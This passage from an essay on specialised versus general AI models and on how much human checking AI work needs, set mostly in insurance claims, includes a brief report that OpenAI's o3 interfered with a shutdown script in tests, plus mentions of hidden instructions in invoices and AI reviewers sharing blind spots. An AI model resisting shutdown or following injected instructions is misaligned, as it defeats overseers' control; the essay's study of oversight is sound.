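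A specialised model has also beaten general ones on ordinary office text. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, a paper published by Cambridge's business school, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop tested a small model that sorts regulatory documents into categories. On money-laundering rules, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model they rented from a provider, by 16 points. On cryptocurrency rules, it led general models by 21 points. The researchers also give these leads as percentages of the general models' scores, which implies scores of about 58 against 42 on money laundering and 50 against 29 on cryptocurrency. Both kinds of model therefore made enough errors to need checking.

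The small model cost one-eightieth as much to run and could process about 250,000 pages a day on a single graphics processor. The leading general models gave different answers to an identical question up to 100 times as often as the small model did, which would make their error rates harder to measure. In a three-step workflow, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop used the small model to classify documents and a general model to extract text from them. This workflow correctly processed 64% more money-laundering documents than one that used the best general model throughout. It also reduced human review time by about 40% compared with labelling by hand.

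Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop were testing their own model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they compared it with, is now old. The advantage also shrank on categories that weren't in the training data, where a version trained on several subjects scored 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for the open model it was built from. Still, the small model is so much cheaper to run that it could remain the better choice for millions of pages even if a newer general model matched its accuracy.

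### Models trained on a company's own data

Intercom sells customer-service software, including Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions. In 2026 it replaced the general model inside Fin with its own model, Apex. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* calls Apex "objectively the highest performing, fastest, and cheapest model for customer service". According to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026), the company started from an open model that it hasn't named and trained it further on private data.

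Intercom's figures come from its own tests, and there doesn't seem to be an independent one. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports them as the share of customers' problems that Fin resolved without a person:

| Model inside Fin | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

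Intercom's *The age of vertical models is here* gives a more impressive example, a games company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. But Fin had previously used Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, so switching to any newer model might have produced much of that rise. The specialised model led GPT-5.4 by two points. That lead is still worth having, because Fin handles more than two million conversations a week and two points would mean about 40,000 fewer that need a person. However, a problem may count as resolved even if the customer didn't get a correct answer, which would matter more to an insurer than to a games company.

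Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has taken a similar approach with its Composer models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two stages of training. The first improved the model's general knowledge of code, and the second rewarded it for good results on software tasks. A shorter post on Cursor's website, also titled *Composer 2 technical report*, says Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work, and describes this as competitive with the strongest general models.

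DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench. Cursor says that public tests describe tasks too fully, whereas real requests are short and ambiguous. That may be true, and a firm should care most about its own users' work. But Cursor also uses CursorBench throughout training, so a lead there is weaker evidence than a lead on a test its developers had never seen. The independent results suggest that Composer 2.5 is slightly less able than the best general models and costs less.

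### What the successful specialists have in common

Several of these systems learn from data that general models lack, sometimes because the data are private. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gives the example of invoice processing. A general model can read the supplier's name, the date and the total on an invoice. But invoices almost never list the account that the payment should come from, because the supplier doesn't know how its customer keeps its books. Clerks may also code similar invoices differently without recording why. A model can learn such habits only from the company's own records or from the people who work there.

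On the claims desk, this favours a general model for reading the date of loss and a specialised one for estimating repairs, where the insurer has years of its own payment records to train it on. Private data don't always require a specialised model, though, because the insurer could give a general model the 20 most similar past claims along with each new one. The essay recommends building on a general model in a way like this, because training on invoices alone would teach a model nothing about the world they describe.

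In other cases, the data aren't text. Protein structures and air-pressure readings, for example, make up little of a language model's training data, so its broad training helps less with them.

Exact feedback helps specialised models too. A chess game has a clear result, and a programming model can run its code against tests. Jiang and colleagues think specialisation has lasted best where answers are easy to check, because developers can then train a model towards a clear target. They think education models lack this advantage because there is no agreed measure of good educational judgement. But exact feedback doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Programming contests provide it, and o3 still overtook o1-ioi because OpenAI could use the same feedback to train a general model. The advantage lasts longer when the feedback is also private, like Intercom's record of resolved conversations.

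Finally, a job may put tight limits on cost or delay. A caller won't wait ten seconds for each reply, and Intercom sells a light version of Apex for phone calls. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains Composer's specialisation by arguing that a model's parameters can hold only so much, so using all of them for software engineering makes the model better at that task and cheaper to run. This conflicts with the argument from transfer, but both could be right for models of different sizes. A very large model has room for history and chemistry as well as code, while a small one may not.

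### How long a lead has to last

A specialised model can pay for itself even if a general model eventually overtakes it. Suppose an insurer's own model is 10 percentage points more accurate than the best general model, and general models close the gap by 1.25 points a month. The lead lasts 8 months. If the insurer gains an average of $400,000 a month from its model over that time, it should spend at most $3.2 million on developing it.

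The lead averages 5 points over the eight months, so each point is worth $80,000 a month. The gain starts at $800,000 a month and falls steadily to nothing. For a starting lead of *L* points that shrinks by *r* points a month, with each point worth *v* a month, the total is

v × L² / (2r)

The lead is squared because a bigger one is worth more each month and also lasts longer. Half the lead is therefore worth only a quarter as much:

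| Lead at launch | Months until it disappears | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 | $3.2 million |
| 5 points | 4 | $800,000 |
| 2.5 points | 2 | $200,000 |

Delay is expensive for the same reason. If the insurer measures its expected 10-point lead against today's general model and then takes three months to build its own, the lead at launch is only 6.25 points. That lead is worth $1.25 million, so a $2 million project that looked profitable would lose money.

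This calculation assumes that the specialised model stays fixed while general models improve. But an insurer that has already collected its training examples and tests can reuse them with a newer general model. Suppose that retraining costs $300,000 and restores the full 10-point lead. Retraining every eight months brings in $400,000 a month, or $362,500 after retraining costs. Retraining every four months keeps the lead between 5 and 10 points and brings in $600,000 a month, or $525,000 after costs. Better general models then help the insurer, because each one gives its next specialised model a better starting point. Intercom and Cursor both appear to work this way. Intercom says that Apex 2.0 resolved 8.6% more problems than the first version.

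Retraining may not restore the whole lead, because the newer base model may already do some of what the earlier one learned from the insurer's examples. If each retrained model starts with half the lead of the one before, the first retraining gives a 5-point lead worth $800,000, which more than covers its cost. The second gives a 2.5-point lead worth only $200,000, so it loses $100,000. Instead of retraining a second time, the insurer should use the general model as it is, unless its own model is cheaper to run or faster. It can estimate the next lead before paying to retrain by testing the new general model on the same claims, with a few worked examples in each request.

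The $300,000 also has to cover tests to measure the new version's error rate. Handlers may have to relearn where to look for mistakes, because a retrained model can make different ones from the model it replaces.

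## Whether faster, less supervised systems win the market

The second main objection to the proposal is that users and firms may move to agents that don't wait for human review, even if having a person check each step gives better results. An insurer could choose its models well, measure their errors and train its handlers, and still lose customers to a rival that pays claims within a minute without anyone checking them.

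### Gwern's argument from competition

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to the idea that people could keep advanced AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. It ranks the possible routes, and the driver picks one.

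Gwern's first premise is that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Removing the person therefore becomes more attractive as the AI gets faster. If an agent takes 15 minutes to process a claim and a human handler takes five to check it, dropping the check saves a quarter of the total time. If a newer agent cuts the processing to one minute, dropping the same check saves five-sixths.

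Gwern concludes that a firm may benefit from replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many ways but faster or cheaper. One of his premises is that the person contributes less over time, because overseers lose their skills and eventually spoil more than they correct. He cites airline accidents, most of which he attributes to human error, and questions whether pilots make flying safer overall. But a count of accidents leaves out the ones that pilots prevented, so it can't show whether they do.

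Gwern's third premise is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for a route, for example, wants to reach the destination without having to drive. Gwern concludes that some people will choose agents, and that in markets or wars those who don't will fall behind. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down, but he expects the pressure to use agents to continue.

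The arithmetic in the first premise is correct, but how much the delay matters depends on how long the rest of the process takes. Trading programs compete over fractions of a second, but a customer with a burst pipe may wait three days for an insurance payment, and a five-minute check adds about 0.1% to that. Handlers can also work on different claims at the same time, so an insurer that wants faster checks can hire more of them. In most office work, the argument is therefore more about wages than speed. Speed also matters less when the work is unreliable. If an agent completes day-long tasks correctly half of the time, someone still has to check which ones it got right.

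Trading also shows what can go wrong without human oversight. In 2012, a faulty program cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable if many people had to check its trades. But a firm can let a program trade without approval and still set strict limits on what it may buy and how much.

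Many programmers have behaved as Gwern would expect. Most Claude Code users have turned off at least some of its permission requests, and the software company that He and colleagues studied let AI take over part of its code review. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* similarly argues that developers build agents because they make business sense and users want them.

Insurers have been less consistent. Allianz automates many of its German pet claims from start to finish but keeps a person in charge of small payments for spoiled food. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, which may be one reason so many have stopped approving each action.

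### Whether freedom to act makes an AI more capable

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to just answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games didn't contain.

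Most of his examples involve choices made during training or computation, such as which pictures to train on or how long to spend processing a hard one. None of these choices requires an AI to act on the world without approval. A model that learned by trial and error can still be used in a tool that only returns six fields from an invoice.

Narrow tools are harder to defend when the work involves gathering information. An agent that can open the whole file can use the filing date to interpret 03/08, while a tool that receives only the invoice can't. The insurer could get most of this benefit by letting the tool read the file but not change anything, send anything or pay anyone. Wider access would bring back the risk from instructions hidden in invoices. Gwern gives this little weight in his comparison of agents and tools.

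### Ngo on whether bounded services would last

Drexler expected a large collection of bounded services to do whatever a general agent could do. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he doubted the services would stay competitive. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

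One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would share that impression. He also expected systems that learn how to divide work among their parts to beat systems in which people specify each part's job. And if many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system that can pick up new tasks quickly.

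The point about shared abilities has held up well, since a single language model can now do the work of many services. Whether the point about dividing tasks holds depends on the job. Writing an essay is unusually ill-suited to a sequence of separate steps. Claims handling suits this approach better because insurers already divide it so that several people can work on a claim and others can audit it.

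Ngo's argument about oversight is similar to Gwern's. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate AIs would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. But a company could still have a reason to keep an executive who never improves on the AIs' decisions, because shareholders can dismiss or sue that executive.

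### The rise and decline of centaur chess

Chess is the standard example of people and computers working well together for a time. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player could use a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that he hoped these partnerships would produce the highest level of chess ever seen. Later "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any computers they liked, and people called the teams centaurs.

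The best-known result is from 2005, when two amateurs with three computers beat teams of grandmasters who had better hardware, according to the online chronology *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*. People often cite this as proof that a good way of working with computers matters more than chess skill or computing power, though it was only one tournament.

Gwern says the human's role then shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters let several programs suggest moves and picked among them. From about 2007, he says, teams increasingly won because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. By then, people mostly prepared opening moves for the programs to use.

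Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* provides better evidence than any single tournament. It uses a newer program, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances from the eight events of the main freestyle series, held between 2005 and 2008, with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice, when about 50 would be expected if the two groups were equally good. But their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the computers.

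The computer matches with the smallest errors allowed more thinking time than the freestyle games did. Agreeing with one program's choice is also an imperfect sign of good play, and the comparison doesn't show who would have won. Teams and computers were probably about equally good in those years, so Gwern may have dated the turning point a little early.

Evidence from later tournaments is harder to interpret. Thirty entrants played 29 rounds in the 2014 Freestyle Battle, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*. Intagrand, a team of four people, won with 20.5 points, and Alvin Alcala came second with 19.5. Alcala competed alone, running several programs on powerful rented computers, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*.

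Entrants could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or let a program play alone, so the final standings mix the two. Another participant, in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, adds that missed games and human mistakes affected the results. Entrants differed so much in equipment, preparation and attendance that nobody can tell from the standings how much human judgement contributed.

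Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) says that for years chess programs had been too strong for human-computer ("centaur") teams to make sense. Choosing between programs had become useful again because the leading ones work in different ways, but another program now makes that choice.

### What carries over from chess to other work

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a 2018 comment in which Gwern drew a general lesson from this history. He said that the centaur era had lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go, and argued that anyone could have foreseen that programs would keep improving until the person became a liability. A reader objected that games with full information and a limited set of moves are weak evidence about the whole range of human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy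 to generalise from chess while it favoured human-machine teams. This is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection.

The part of the history that carries over best is that people stopped adding value once a program was good enough that their interventions did more harm than good, even if it wasn't perfect. Theory also predicts this once an AI passes a certain level of ability. People didn't keep their value by moving from choosing moves to choosing between programs either, which gives an insurer reason to doubt that its handlers can keep theirs by moving from checking claims to deciding which tool to trust.

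In chess, playing with a computer is also a separate skill from playing without one. Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities* reports that Krakowski, Luger and Raisch studied 3,281 competitions and compared the same players' results with and without computers. Players' skill at ordinary chess was either unrelated to their skill at playing with a computer or negatively related to it. An insurer therefore can't assume that its best claims handlers will be the best at checking the AI's work, and should test them on it.

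Chess is a poor guide to claims handling for other reasons too. Both players and the program see the whole board, while a loss adjuster may know about damp that doesn't appear in any photograph. Everyone also agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself. Claims have no agreed measure of success, and a tool that learns to reduce payouts or complaints may learn the wrong thing.

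Mistakes also do less harm in chess. A program that loses a game can play another, while a wrong refusal can harm a customer before anyone corrects it. Chess therefore gives good reason to expect people to add less on well-defined steps, such as extracting a date, but much weaker reason to expect this for decisions that depend on local knowledge or on someone's idea of fairness.

### When AI gets cheaper faster than checking does

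Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also expect firms to use more AI than people can check, but they regard this as a danger. Their paper, from February 2026, compares two costs for each task. In the simpler version of the model, these are:

cost of having AI do the task = i / K

cost of checking the result = w × t / S

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. In the second formula, *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a programming error or years for a bad investment.

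A firm gives a task to AI when AI can do it for less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its checking budget, *B*. Tasks that a firm would give to AI but can't afford to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone.

Suppose AI is cheaper than people for 30% of tasks, people can afford to check 60% of tasks, and being in one group makes a task no more or less likely to be in the other. The table shows what happens when *K* doubles and checkers then lose a third of their experience, assuming the values of *i* and *t* are evenly spread.

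| | AI is cheaper | Firms can afford to check | AI is cheaper and firms can check | AI is cheaper but checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 60% | 18% | 12% |
| *K* doubles | 60% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Checkers lose experience | 60% | 40% | 24% | 36% |

The first change doubles both the amount of AI work that firms can afford to check and the amount that they can't. The second change moves another 12% of tasks into the risk zone, even though the AI is the same.

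The model assumes that AI gets cheaper faster than checking does. Computing power appears only in the first formula, so it can't make checking cheaper. The model also assumes that enough computing power eventually automates every task, because the formula allows no exceptions. Both may be reasonable guesses about the future, but the model can't be evidence for them.

The formula for checking includes the wait until the result is known to be right or wrong, on the grounds that the checker remains responsible for it until then. That makes sense for an investment fund, but a handler who compares a date with an invoice finds out at once whether the date is right, even if a customer's complaint would take months to arrive. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to do. They also say that better tools for following what an AI did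 would lower the cost of checking.

They are more sceptical about using AI to check AI, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. They represent this in their model with a large penalty, whose size they assume. Models do tend to share errors, but AI review isn't always worse than human review. In Anthropic's test, the AI reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

The model also predicts that AI systems drift away from what people want when checking falls behind. It measures the pressure to drift by subtracting the share of tasks that firms can afford to check from the share that AI does more cheaply. In the first two rows of the table, this difference is zero or less, so the model predicts no drift, even though firms can't afford to check 12% of tasks in the first row and 24% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that the risk comes from these unchecked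 tasks and use the difference as a rough gauge.

As evidence that agents can depart from their instructions, the paper cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When o3 was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven. The result shows that an agent may override a control to finish its task. But it comes from one older model in a staged test, and it doesn't show that the problem gets worse with less checking.

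### Where future checkers come from

The loss of experience in the last row of the table is central to the theory. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to check work by first doing it themselves. When AI takes over the routine tasks that juniors used to do, fewer people gain the experience to supervise it later, a problem they call the missing junior loop. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in 1983.

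In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work, *T_m*, and on deliberate practice, *T_sim*, and fades at a rate *d*. It settles at

S = (T_m + T_sim) / d

Suppose handlers spend 40% of their time processing claims by hand and their experience fades by 10% a year. Their experience then settles at 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. If AI halves the manual work, their experience falls to 2 and every check costs twice as much. Spending 20% of their time on practice cases would bring their experience back to 4.

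In the equation, time spent checking adds nothing to experience, so a handler who reviews every step but never does any of them gains none. That is probably too pessimistic, since people can learn from reviewing other people's work, and perhaps from reviewing a tool's. Still, an insurer that adopts oversight at each step can't rely on the checks alone to train its future checkers. It could have new handlers process some claims from start to finish without AI.

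Simulated cases could also help, and AI can produce them cheaply. But Catalini and colleagues point out that if a simulation can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can probably learn to do that task too. Experts face a similar problem whenever they correct a tool, because their corrections can become training data for its replacement.

Some evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer juniors. The paper cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in August 2026 put the gap at 19%. In the earlier research, employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace work, and held steady or grew where they use it to assist. These findings don't show that the next generation will be worse at checking, which would take years to measure.

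### Who pays for unchecked errors

A firm may sensibly leave AI work unchecked even when checking would be better overall. Suppose that an insurer's AI tool is wrong on 2% of claims, and that checking a claim costs the insurer £4 and catches every error. Each uncaught error costs the insurer £100 and the customer £300. Checking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × £400 = £8 per claim, twice what it costs. But the insurer's share of that loss is only £2, so it saves £2 per claim by not checking.

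This lets firms keep the savings from unchecked AI while others bear part of the harm, so Catalini and colleagues say that competitive markets will systematically spend too little on checking. They sketch this part of the theory and leave the full formal treatment to a later version of their paper. They do prove that a larger checking budget never reduces the share of tasks that firms can afford to check, but this is close to true by definition.

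Liability is the most direct way to raise the budget for checking. If the insurer in the example had to compensate customers for half of their losses, each error would cost it £250 and its expected loss would rise to £5 per claim, so a £4 check that caught every error would pay for itself. But if handlers catch only half of the errors, the check saves the insurer just £2.50 per claim, and it would still skip the check. Even if the insurer had to cover customers' losses in full, the check would only break even.

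Customers may also pay more for work that comes with a guarantee. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell guaranteed results more often than access to software, and to compete on their ability to cover the cost of failures. They recommend that people set the goal, let AI do the work, then verify the result and take responsibility for it, which is closer to checking the finished work than to overseeing each step.

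Competition protects customers only from errors they can see. The owner of the burst pipe will notice a refusal and may complain, post a bad review or switch insurers. A customer who receives £40 too little for a carpet may never find out. An insurer therefore has a commercial reason to check its refusals carefully, but much less reason to look for small underpayments unless a regulator or auditor does so first.

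## General models in narrow workflows, with selective checks

An insurer can give a whole claim to one general model, limit what the model can access, and have handlers check its work only where a check is worth its cost. A second AI could do some of the checking. This is a middle option between using five narrow tools, each with its own check, and letting an agent pay claims unsupervised.

### One general model with limited access

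Suppose a general model can read every document in one customer's claim and draft a decision letter. It can't send the letter, pay anyone, change the policy record or open another customer's file.

This arrangement keeps much of what makes general models attractive. The model can use the filing date to interpret the date 03/08 and handle an unfamiliar form without new training, and the insurer can switch to a better model when one appears. The limits also preserve some benefits of a narrow tool. The insurer can test the model on past claims of the same kind, and the worst the model can do by itself is write a bad draft.

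However, the error rate is harder to measure for a whole decision than for a date. The insurer could partly solve this by having the model record its intermediate results, such as the date of loss and the page it came from. A hidden instruction in an invoice could still raise the sum in the draft, so someone has to check the sum before the insurer pays it.

As with a narrow tool, the insurer has to enforce these limits outside the model. Jarmak cites a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the main data and the recovery copy, and points out that a warning in an agent's prompt doesn't reduce the possible damage.

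Intercom's Fin is a commercial example of a general model doing one job. It used Claude to answer customers' questions until Intercom replaced Claude with its own model, so a company with enough private data may not keep using a general model. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the restrictions on a general model in more detail, though for a research system. The model checks other AI work inside a sealed environment with no network access. It can read the source files but not change them, and it can write to only one folder. The same set-up handles legal memos, spreadsheets and code, because everything specific to one kind of document is in short guides that the model consults.

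### When a check pays

A check prevents harm only if there is an error and the person catches it. It is therefore worth making when

chance of error × chance of catching it × harm avoided > cost of the check

As in Lijo's threshold, the harm avoided by catching an error is what the error would have cost later, minus the cost of fixing it now. Suppose the harm avoided is $5,000 for a wrong claims decision, handlers catch 60% of errors, and a check costs $15. If the tool is wrong on 2% of claims, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60, which is more than it costs. If the tool is wrong on 0.1% of claims, a check is worth only $3. The break-even error rate is $15 / (0.6 × $5,000) = 0.5%.

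The second result probably still overstates the check's value, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The rule also ignores the harm done when handlers wrongly change correct decisions. If they do this to 1% of correct decisions, at an average cost of $1,000, each check does about $10 of harm. At a 2% error rate, the check is still worth about $50. At 0.1%, it does more harm than good, even if it costs nothing.

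Checks at different steps can also duplicate each other. If an end check would catch 60% of the errors that a check at step 2 catches, the earlier check is worth only 40% of $60, or $24. It is then worth making if it costs $15, but not if it costs $30. An insurer should therefore judge each check by what it adds to the existing ones.

### Finding the claims that need a check

The rule is most useful when an insurer can tell risky claims from safe ones. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 10,000 claims, 40 of them in 1,000 unusual claims. The other assumptions stay the same, so checking a claim that contains an error saves an expected $3,000.

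| Claims checked | Errors among them | Cost of checks | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| The 1,000 unusual claims | 40 | $15,000 | $120,000 | $105,000 |
| 1,000 claims chosen at random | 5 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

The entire gain comes from knowing where the errors are. An insurer that checks the 1,000 claims with the lowest reported confidence will get results close to the last row if that confidence has little to do with the model's errors, and worse results if the model is most confident when it is wrong.

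Trusting the model's stated confidence can also lead the insurer to skip worthwhile checks. If a model reports 99.9% confidence on a group of claims but is right on only 98% of them, the rule values each check at $3 when it is worth $60. This is a practical problem, since routing by confidence gained almost nothing in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

The insurer is safer using error rates it has measured itself for each type of claim. It also has to keep checking a random sample of the claims it considers safe. Otherwise it will record errors only where it already expects them, and its records will seem to confirm that it is checking the right claims.

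### Irreversible steps

When an error is hard to undo, catching it in time avoids more harm, so a check pays at a lower error rate. Here are the break-even points for the same $15 check:

| Error | Harm avoided by catching it now | Check pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item description in a draft that someone will read again | $50 | 50% |
| Wrong decision sent to a customer | $5,000 | 0.5% |
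| Contractor demolishes a wall that could have been dried out | $50,000 | 0.05% |

A tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time needs a check before it orders a demolition, but not before it sends an ordinary decision.

Very low error rates are also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that a tool is wrong on fewer than 0.05% of demolition orders, an insurer would need about 6,000 correct orders in a row. Most insurers will never have that many. This supports Jarmak's advice to give an agent more authority over one class of action at a time, without counting its record in one class as evidence for another, and to keep a minimum of human approval permanently.

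Making the step reversible sometimes costs less than checking it immediately. If the insurer holds each payment for a day, a customer or a second system has time to catch a mistake, so an immediate check prevents less harm.

### Selective reading in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence for selective checking comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. The trial tested whether an AI score could identify which mammograms needed the second reading. It used Transpara, a specialised AI system, so it provides evidence about selective checks but not about general models.

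In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe an AI system that scored each examination from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level.

| AI score | Approximate share of examinations | Radiologists | Other help from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | None beyond the score |
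| 8–9 | 20% | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but turned on the marks only after reading the images themselves. They had instructions to call a woman back for more tests if her examination scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

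Selective reading made sense because the score was informative. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening were in the top tenth of scores. If screening finds 50 cancers among 10,000 women, about 44 would be in the 1,000 women with the highest scores and six in the other 9,000. A second reading in the top group is then more than 60 times as likely to involve a detectable cancer as one in the rest. However, the top tenth contained only 45% of interval cancers, which are those found after a clear result and before the next screening. The score was therefore a weaker guide to the cancers that radiologists had missed.

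*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main result, and Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts of interval cancers.

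| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, without a significant rise in false alarms. Most of the reduction in work was inevitable, since nine-tenths of the examinations had one reader instead of two. The rise in detection was less predictable, and may have come from the scores, the marks or the instruction to call back the top 1%. The trial can't distinguish their effects.

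The 12% reduction in interval cancers described in news reports could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

The two groups were similar at the start, so about the same number of women in each probably had cancer. Yet the AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which is reassuring. However, *Augmentation or erosion* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

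This also affects how to interpret the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding a harmless cancer raises it just as finding a dangerous one does.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, an analysis of whether the approach is worth its cost was still under way in January 2026. Gommers said the study doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial supports using fewer human checks, but it didn't test removing them entirely, because every mammogram still had at least one human reader.

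*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) summarises ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, which compared several ways of reading the same examinations. One radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04), and so did AI alone (0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). If the result for AI alone holds elsewhere, the case for keeping a human reader will have to rest on a benefit other than finding more cancers, such as fewer false alarms.

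Doctors can also use an AI score to decide who gets a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores indicated a high risk. Early detection failed less than a fifth as often in women who had an extra MRI scan as in those who didn't. Both groups had high AI scores, so the result shows the value of the scan for these women more than the value of using AI to select them.

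### When one AI checks another

An AI checker costs far less than a person, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a claims tool is wrong on 2% of claims and a second model reviews each draft. If the reviewer catches 95% of the errors, 0.1% of claims are still wrong. A human check that costs $15 is then worth $3, so the insurer can drop it. If the reviewer is prone to most of the same mistakes as the tool and catches 40% of the errors, 1.2% of claims are still wrong and the human check is worth $36.

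Even the weaker reviewer is worth running, because it prevents $40 of harm per claim and might cost a few cents. But the insurer could overestimate it and drop a human check that is still worth its cost.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more accurate language models make more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. They tested 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. They adapted the error-consistency measure of Geirhos and colleagues to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take into account the probability each model gives to each answer.

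Nine models also marked other models' answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model, although the small Qwen model got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and the Llama model got 51%. The bias towards similar models remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

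These are associations, and the models are now old. Multiple-choice questions also differ from office work, where a checker can open the source documents. The judging models had to rely on what they already knew, and shared mistakes should matter most in that situation.

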